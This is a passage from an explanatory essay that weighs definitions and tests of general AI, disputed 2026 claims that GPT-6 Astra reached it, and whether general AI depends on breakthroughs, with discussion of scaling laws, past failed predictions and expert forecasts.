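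Fourati is right that skill in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory in a job that lasts for months. But a strict average can mislead. A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Strict averages make sense only for abilities that nothing else can replace, and people have to decide which those are before calculating the average.

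He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the best models now score over 95% on those puzzles, and it would be odd to conclude that they are 95% of the way to general AI.

### DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by giving no total. Their taxonomy, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testing a system would take three stages:

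1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that no model can train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

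The result is a profile in which a system might, for example, outperform 99% of people at reasoning but only 10% at learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real work, while a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings.

Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but probably still well below half. A system could therefore miss this standard and still have a profile like that of many capable adults.

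Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because customers use the parts together and developers often don't disclose how they work. One drawback, they admit, is that a model then seems more intelligent when somebody gives it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the taxonomy came out. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties, out of ten, where the gaps were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning is among the abilities most in dispute.

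### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which humans, but the sensible comparison is with people who do the work for a living, because doing surgery better than a random adult, for example, would not make a system's surgery worth paying for.

It is also unclear how to measure "most". In an economy with 60 carers who earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $90,000 each, an AI system that outperformed all the engineers and none of the carers would cover 40% of the jobs but two-thirds of the wages. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney makes a related objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses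 to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over care and ethical judgment.

Morris and colleagues point out that a system might be able to do a job that the law reserves for people. Its economic value would then be zero for reasons unrelated to its ability, so they would judge a system by what it could do, even if it isn't allowed to do it. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The phrase "economically valuable work" seems to include it, but they note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company was not thinking of robots.

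Current systems probably fall short of general AI, whichever measure is used. Todd's test is whether an employer would prefer an AI system to a person for almost any job. In Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, no model met the standard for an employee. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one case, but running a shop is an ordinary job of the kind Todd's test covers.

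### Whether language models were general in 2023

Some researchers think these yardsticks ask for too much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that general AI already existed. Their argument, which Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, discusses with Agüera y Arcas, is roughly this:

1. Generality is about range, and the level of performance is a separate matter. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.
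2. Language models can discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples, including tasks that nobody directly trained them to do.
3. They are therefore general, even if they are often clumsy.

Morris and colleagues agree that range is crucial but reply that it also needs a standard of performance. They don't count mathematics as part of a model's range if the model can attempt it but is not reliably correct.

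A dispute over whether a system is general AI is about facts if the two sides would predict different results on the same test, and about the definition if they would predict the same results and still disagree. Here both sides could have looked at the same answers from GPT-4, right and wrong, and kept their positions, so the dispute is mainly about the definition. Morris and colleagues' scheme even allows for this view, since it classes the same models as Emerging AGI.

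Their definition is better because range without any standard is too easy to achieve. A program that guessed at every question would cover every subject.

Agüera y Arcas also makes the factual claim that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People don't work this way, since brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do mathematics and play chess. He replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and can use other programs where they are weak. The growth of their abilities since 2023 supports him to some extent. But GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for vision and none for memory storage, so the other abilities do not all come with language.

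Musser also quotes two early advocates of general AI who disagree with him. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and would learn much better. Like Chollet, he is asking for efficient learning, so he too disagrees about the definition. Ben Goertzel finds that GPT-6 Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing the same things as Goertzel, but faster, sounds more like evidence for human-level ability than against it. His point about creativity is a dispute about facts rather than the definition. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 count against it as a claim about AI in general, though models other than Astra made most of them.

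In early 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that current models already have human-level intelligence. They said, in part, that it would be unfair to require machines to be perfect or good at everything, since people can be intelligent without being either. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs recommends a reply by the philosopher Edward Feser, who considers the group's definition of intelligence inadequate.

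Chen and colleagues are right that a general system need not be perfect, and Morris and colleagues also accept that it may fail some tasks. But lacking a skill is different from being unable to acquire it. Someone who knows no Finnish could learn it in a few years. If a model's gaps remain however much experience it has, they are more serious than that person's. Changing the definition of general AI does not answer the factual question of how well models can learn after deployment.

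### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

Claims that AGI had arrived became more prominent when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

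Huang gave no argument. Brockman stressed that Astra could control a computer, moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. He also publicized its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. These two points support a reasonable case for generality, based on range and quick learning. A system that can use a computer can attempt almost any office task, and a system that needs fewer actions than people to learn unfamiliar games can adapt to tasks that nobody prepared it for.

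An AI system's ability to attempt professional tasks is weak evidence that general AI has arrived, because the system may not do them well. Astra, for example, scored below 50% on AutomationBench's professional tasks. The case from ARC-AGI-3 is stronger, but that benchmark covers only games with fixed rules.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on general AI, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. The evidence for Astra was strong on several of these tests, but nobody had tested it directly on others.

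The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check, so the discovery is little evidence of Astra's own creativity.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra general AI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was general AI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes, and Astra was much weaker in that version of the test. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers adaptability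 but not many other parts of intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test.

Walsh also said he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". This is a factual dispute, because Brockman could accept the challenge and somebody could run the tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for years. His main question, also a factual one, was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended work. Epoch AI's results in October and November largely supported his view.

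Fortune (2026) reported that Huang said Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Such an incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Fortune also reported that Huang had made an AGI claim on a podcast in March, so his view did not depend on Astra. On the day of Huang's September post, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

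Huxiu argues that the controversy over whether general AI has arrived proves that it hasn't, because nobody would dispute it if it had. This doesn't follow, since people who define general AI differently could still disagree about a machine even if they knew everything it could do.

### Ten tasks and the charge of moving goalposts

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Using ten entirely separate systems would not count. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds at eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it does not.

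| Level of person required | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
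| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

In a September post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. He may have been too strict about the last one, since Astra had formalized the Navier–Stokes proof. But one success does not show that an AI can handle arbitrary proofs, as the bet requires. The suggested test is 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

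The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He co-wrote the ten-ability definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with a list that includes prize-winning work. Forrester has a point, because a system could do all the ordinary and expert tasks on that list, formalize any proof, and still have only seven successes. To reach eight, it would have to write a book or a screenplay, or make a discovery, at a level that almost no human reaches.

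Success at eight tasks in the bet would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agree, but failure would not show that a system was less capable than an ordinary person. The four tasks for ordinary adults would test that more fairly.

Forrester concludes that Astra is barely Competent, a level that requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed list of these tasks, and Epoch AI's results for office work are evidence against the conclusion. The claim is plausible for tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, where recent models are strongest, but much less plausible for work that takes weeks or depends on judgment.

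Before Astra came out, Todd compared AI with four definitions of general AI and concluded that it met none of them: DeepMind's Levels, the ten-ability score, OpenAI's definition, and Geoffrey Hinton's standard of nearly all human cognitive tasks. Some of his evidence is now out of date. For example, he said that models often failed at simple web navigation, which current models do much better. He also said that models struggled with other things, such as dealing with people who are trying to cheat them and learning from long experience. New tests are needed to show how far Astra or its successors have overcome these weaknesses.

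He also answers people who say that models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right harness. He argues that if nobody has built that harness, nobody has built general AI. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by its potential, but even they require a demonstration that it can do the tasks, which nobody can give with a harness that hasn't been built.

Todd would prefer people to stop arguing about the term and say what they expect a system to do, such as automate AI research or most remote office work. Many of the disputes would then be factual, but people would still have to decide how reliable a system must be to count as having automated a job.

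### What depended on the term in contracts and law

For several years, a great deal of money could have depended on how general AI was defined. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, Microsoft had rights only to technology that fell short of general AI, so declaring that general AI had arrived could have cut off its access to newer models. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced this condition. Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement and had become more of a concept for OpenAI's mission, so he could speak of "the AGI era" without affecting the contract. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a different term, "general-purpose AI model". Such a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for use in many other systems. The Act does not require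 it to match people, so a company can have legal duties for a general-purpose model that nobody considers general AI. Companies have extra duties for the most capable of these models, and the Act presumes that this group includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

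## Breakthroughs and whether general AI depends on them

Many people who deny that general AI has arrived also believe that present methods will never produce it, however large the models become, and that it will require a new invention. Others think more computing power and steady engineering will be enough. The two sides often also disagree about how big an invention must be to count as new.

### Three sizes of advance

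Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three sizes. Routine research and engineering improves existing methods in small steps. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the advance that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, as pretrained transformers did. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a network design that lets each token draw information directly from other tokens in the text. Pretraining trains a model on a huge, general collection of text before it is adapted to particular jobs. Researchers had usually built separate models for tasks such as translation and summarization, but within a few years they could start from the same pretrained model for all of them.

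Khoja and Hiscott expect routine research to close most of the remaining gaps. For vision, they cite a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8%, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, and people average 88.9%. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reasoning models, which they give as an example of a standard breakthrough, arrived between the two releases.

They define the sizes by example, so people can disagree about where an advance belongs. Reasoning models combined reinforcement learning, which is decades old, with writing out steps, which earlier models already did when users asked. One could call that good engineering, but it is more useful to ask whether the older method would have produced the same ability with more computing power, data and routine work. Shojaee and colleagues' comparison suggests it would not have fully done so, since ordinary models given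 as many tokens still did worse than reasoning models on moderately difficult puzzles.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the newest models improved because of a breakthrough or because their developers did more of what they were already doing. After GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize called the model "a noticeable step-function change". But Marcus complained on the day the model was released that little was known about how it worked.

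### The argument for dependence

People who think general AI depends on a breakthrough usually argue along these lines:

1. General AI needs a certain ability, C.
2. Present methods do not produce C.
3. More computing power, data and routine engineering will not produce C either.
4. General AI therefore needs a breakthrough.

The conclusion follows from the premises if C means the same thing throughout, but its meaning can easily shift. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. Even if he is right, general AI needs only roughly human abilities, and most people are not geniuses. It may therefore need a much more modest kind of creativity than the one Zahavy says models lack.

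Critics of present methods have proposed several candidates for C.

### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's candidate for the next breakthrough is an understanding of the physical world. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports that at an event in Seoul on 12 October he predicted it would not come from ever-larger language models. He thinks these models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He also pointed out that nobody has built a robot that does tasks without training, or a level 5 self-driving car, which could drive anywhere a person could. Yet he said any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*).

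General AI may not need this ability if it covers only work on a computer. If it includes physical work, LeCun has good evidence that machines lack the ability. However, level 5 is a high standard, and driverless taxis already carry passengers within set areas of several cities.

LeCun supports the claim that more text will not help with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, close to all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes per token, that comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

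16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child has therefore taken in about as much data through her eyes alone as the model has from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation counts raw data, which is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The sentence "the glass fell and broke" takes a few dozen bytes, while watching the same event for three seconds takes six megabytes, most of which show an unchanging kitchen. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence, although they learn a great deal by touch and hearing.

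The figures also weaken the comparison with the teenager. At LeCun's rate, a 16-year-old has taken in more than 400 terabytes of visual data before her first driving lesson, so she isn't learning to drive from only a few hours of experience.

If text is not enough, developers could add video, which would not require a breakthrough. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the claim that present methods cannot learn well enough from video. He argues that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can do this for every possible next image. Even an image of 64 by 64 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible forms, a number with 1,234 digits. LeCun's design avoids this problem by using a world model that predicts compact descriptions instead of images. But existing programs already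 generate realistic video without listing every possible image, so the difficulty may be the amount of computation required. Robots using each approach have worked in unfamiliar places, and it is too early to say whether LeCun's design is necessary.

### Learning from little experience

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Chollet has made the related argument since 2019 that developers can improve a system's skill with more data without making it any better at learning. For both, C is roughly the ability to learn new things as efficiently as people do.

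General AI plainly needs something like this. It is now less clear that present methods lack it, because GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which Chollet helped to found, said that Astra had met its standard for the games. ARC Prize is now working out how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. But Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it could learn a game quickly, and it learned within its context, so the games don't show whether a model could learn a job over several months.

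### Lasting memory

Learning over months requires memory, which Demis Hassabis named as a key missing ability in August 2025, according to Khoja and Hiscott. That December, he said he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He also said developers should push scaling as far as it would go, because larger versions of present systems would be at least a key component of general AI and might be all of it. This is a much weaker claim than LeCun's, because Hassabis allows that no breakthrough may be needed.

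The first two premises hold well for memory, because most jobs require it and the leading models' weights seem to stay fixed during use. The claim that routine work will not help is more doubtful, because longer contexts and better notes already provide some lasting learning.

### Work that no program can check

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) gives a different reason to think that extending current methods will not be enough. He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general ability. The proof depended on months of guidance from Alpöge, on Lean, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov,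 an impressive feat that did not generalize to much else.

The comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, because Claude models can write software and summarize contracts, and Deep Blue could do neither. But Marcus's point about checking is probably the best current argument that general AI depends on breakthroughs. More computing power lets a model make more attempts, but it does not provide the score that reinforcement learning needs. LeCun makes the same exception for mathematics and software. He said in Seoul that in other fields AI mostly replays knowledge people have accumulated, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

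Routine work might still succeed in two ways. Developers could find ways to check many more kinds of tasks, for instance by simulating an office, or the skills a model learns on checkable tasks could transfer to tasks that can't be checked. The evidence for transfer is mixed. Models that score well on programming and mathematics have also become more useful in offices, but they still do about as well as chance when choosing between research proposals.

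### A stronger version of the argument

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), who works at a law firm in New Delhi, argues that neither scaling nor any single new design can produce general AI. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and assigns them to different levels of description, including computation, evolution, law and economics. He holds that no level reduces to another. Economists cannot define money in terms of physics, for example, because coins, banknotes and bank records share no physical property that makes them money. Bakshi concludes that progress at one level does not by itself bring progress at the others.

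This doesn't follow. The same thing can be described at different levels, and one change to it can affect all of those descriptions. For example, teaching a child to read helps her understand contracts, prices and scientific papers, even though law, economics and science remain separate subjects. Still, Bakshi makes five predictions that benchmark results could disprove, so his version is easier to test than most.

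### Scaling laws

People who expect present methods to be enough rely on the fact that language models improve in a regular way. During training, developers measure a model's loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size and the amount of text.

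Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the curve

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant, 1.69, is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If a developer has ten times as much, the best use of it is to multiply both *N* and *D* by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

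| | Model with 70 billion numbers | With ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 |

The total loss falls by only about 4%, but the avoidable part falls by 29%. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. Researchers who later refitted the data got different constants, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, developers could predict a large model's loss from such curves before paying to train it, which gave them the confidence to spend so much.

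### Why a lower loss does not guarantee an ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum. A model that can't do these sums gives the right answer a probability of 1%, so its loss on that token is 4.6, while a model that can do them has a loss close to zero. Learning to do them therefore lowers the average loss by 4.6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00046. The tenfold increase in computing power lowered the average loss by about 150 times as much, so a model could make that whole improvement by getting better at grammar, names and common phrases, without learning to do hard sums.

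A model may also predict well for the wrong reasons, as Vafa and colleagues' network did when it predicted the planets' positions without finding Newton's law. Some of what general AI needs also has little to do with average prediction error. For example, a model with the lowest possible loss would still lack information about where a particular accounting firm sends its letters.

These examples show that scaling laws cannot guarantee a particular ability, but larger models may still gain it, and abilities have often appeared as models grew. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls a 2019 post by the blogger Scott Alexander about GPT-2, which could not reliably count past five. Alexander predicted that GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006 but that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would succeed.

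GPT-3 came out the next year, with much the same design and over 100 times as many adjustable numbers. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for arithmetic, but it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it got three-digit sums right about 80% of the time and four-digit sums about a quarter of the time. Models now do such sums routinely.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton made the best-known general argument for scale in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but in the long run, general methods that make good use of growing computing power perform far better. He identified search and learning as the two such methods. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. AlphaZero illustrates the argument well because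 it learned without data from human games.

Researchers still have to invent methods that can use more computing power, although Sutton's lesson is often taken to mean that developers need only the computing power itself. The transformer is one such method, as is the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Sutton does not think that today's language models are enough, since he wants agents that keep learning from experience. LeCun could also accept the lesson, because a world model that learns from video would improve with computing power. The lesson counts against a particular kind of breakthrough, in which researchers write down how people think and build it into the machine.

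### How earlier claims have turned out

One can also look at how well people have judged the limits of AI. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. The table below lists this claim and others, some about firm limits and some only about what would be hard.

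| Barrier claimed | By whom and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Text cannot teach a model that pushing a table moves what is on it | LeCun, January 2022 | Wrong: models answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
| Language models still can't plan | Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024 | True then; by 2026 the best model beat classical planners on problems with known rules |
| It is misleading to suggest that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis | Marcus, September 2024 | Claude and Alpöge proved it in November 2026 |
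| Methods that rely on checking will help mathematics more than other fields | Marcus, 2024 | Right so far |
| Lasting memory needs a breakthrough | Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025 | Undecided |
| AI will need more actions than people to finish new games | ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Wrong by September for the best model, though still true of brute-force programs |
| GPT-6 Astra will have many problems with open-ended work | Marcus, September 2026 | Right in Epoch AI's tests in October and November |

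Häggström reports that in September 2024 Marcus objected to an OpenAI employee's remark. Marcus still maintains that AI could not have found the proof alone, so he might not accept that he was wrong.

The predictions failed for tasks with clear answers but held for work that is hard to check. ARC Prize's mistake is especially informative because it had designed the games and knew the models' weaknesses well, yet it was wrong within six months. This is a small selection, however, and precise claims are easier to refute than vague ones, such as the claim that models do not really understand anything, which nobody can score.

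The phrase "stochastic parrots" raises a similar difficulty. It dates from 2021 and describes language models as stringing words together by probability without reference to meaning. Aaronson (2026) uses it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A new proof refutes the view that such models can only repeat their training data, but not Searle's view that a machine could give every right answer and understand none of them.

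Successes can be a biased selection too. If AI companies try hundreds of famous problems and announce the ones they solve, the successes may just be the problems that suit machines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good answer for mathematics, but it doesn't extend to fields where nobody can name a comparable test.

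Marcus (2026) claims some other successes in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He recalls warning from 2023 that AI companies would copy one another, cut prices and struggle to make profits. He also warned that models were unreliable, and he cites studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. Falling prices and low profits are evidence about the business of AI, not about whether it needs a breakthrough. Poor returns are weak evidence of unreliability, because a company can also use a reliable tool badly.

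Optimists have also been wrong. The Dartmouth researchers expected a significant advance within one summer. In 2024 Dario Amodei suggested there might be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. So far, that description fits AI's work in mathematics much better than its office work.

### What experts expect

In March 2025, the presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research, including the survey that most directly addresses whether general AI depends on breakthroughs. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

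This is evidence that most responding researchers doubted scaling alone would work. But someone who expected present methods to succeed with one modest addition could also have answered "unlikely", so the result is little evidence of how large the missing advance is. The respondents also answered before nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026 were published.

A much larger survey in 2023 asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, discusses these results. Language models drafted most of the review, and people then checked and revised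 it.

The 69-year gap between these dates is strange, since an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider only whether automation would be feasible. More likely, the gap arises because people imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation". The review also notes that different ways of asking about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The exact dates therefore deserve little trust, although the shift towards earlier dates appears across many methods.

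Forecasters who follow the field closely now expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI would match the best researchers before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so an error in that estimate could change the forecast greatly.

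There is some reason to take early forecasts seriously. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October. The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

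Forecasters also underestimated progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Days before the proof was announced, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the problem would be settled in 2035. A month earlier, Häggström reports, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. But forecasters can only check their predictions against things somebody measures, such as benchmarks, revenue and proofs, and these include the areas where AI has improved fastest. Underestimating AI's progress on FrontierMath does not imply that people have also underestimated how soon a model could run a shop.

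### Needing a breakthrough and taking a long time

These forecasts don't settle whether general AI needs a breakthrough, because a breakthrough can come quickly. Khoja and Hiscott think one is necessary, yet in October 2025 Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability measure at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Shortly before, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that general AI was about a decade away. A breakthrough can also spread fast. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later.

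Work that needs no breakthrough can still take decades. Engineers have been improving self-driving cars since the 1980s, and much of the effort has gone into handling rare situations one by one.

AI may also shorten the search for a breakthrough by doing part of the research. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Häggström thinks AI research draws on much the same ability as mathematics. They are right about part of the work, since a program can measure whether a new training method is faster or lowers the loss. But Epoch AI found that models did worse at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

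A simple formula shows why the rest of the work matters. If AI makes a share *f* of the research *s* times faster, and the other work takes as long as before, a project that would have taken *T* years takes

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a breakthrough would take people ten years, and AI does 60% of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 4.6 years. Making AI infinitely fast at that 60% would only reduce the time to four years, because people still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90% of the work ten times faster, the project would take 1.9 years. Beyond a certain speed, the share of research that AI can do therefore matters more than further gains in speed.

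Choosing which idea to pursue may be a large part of finding a breakthrough, and models are still bad at it. But a laboratory that can try a hundred ideas in the time it once took to try ten may find a good one without choosing any better, if it has enough computing power to run the experiments and can recognize a good result.
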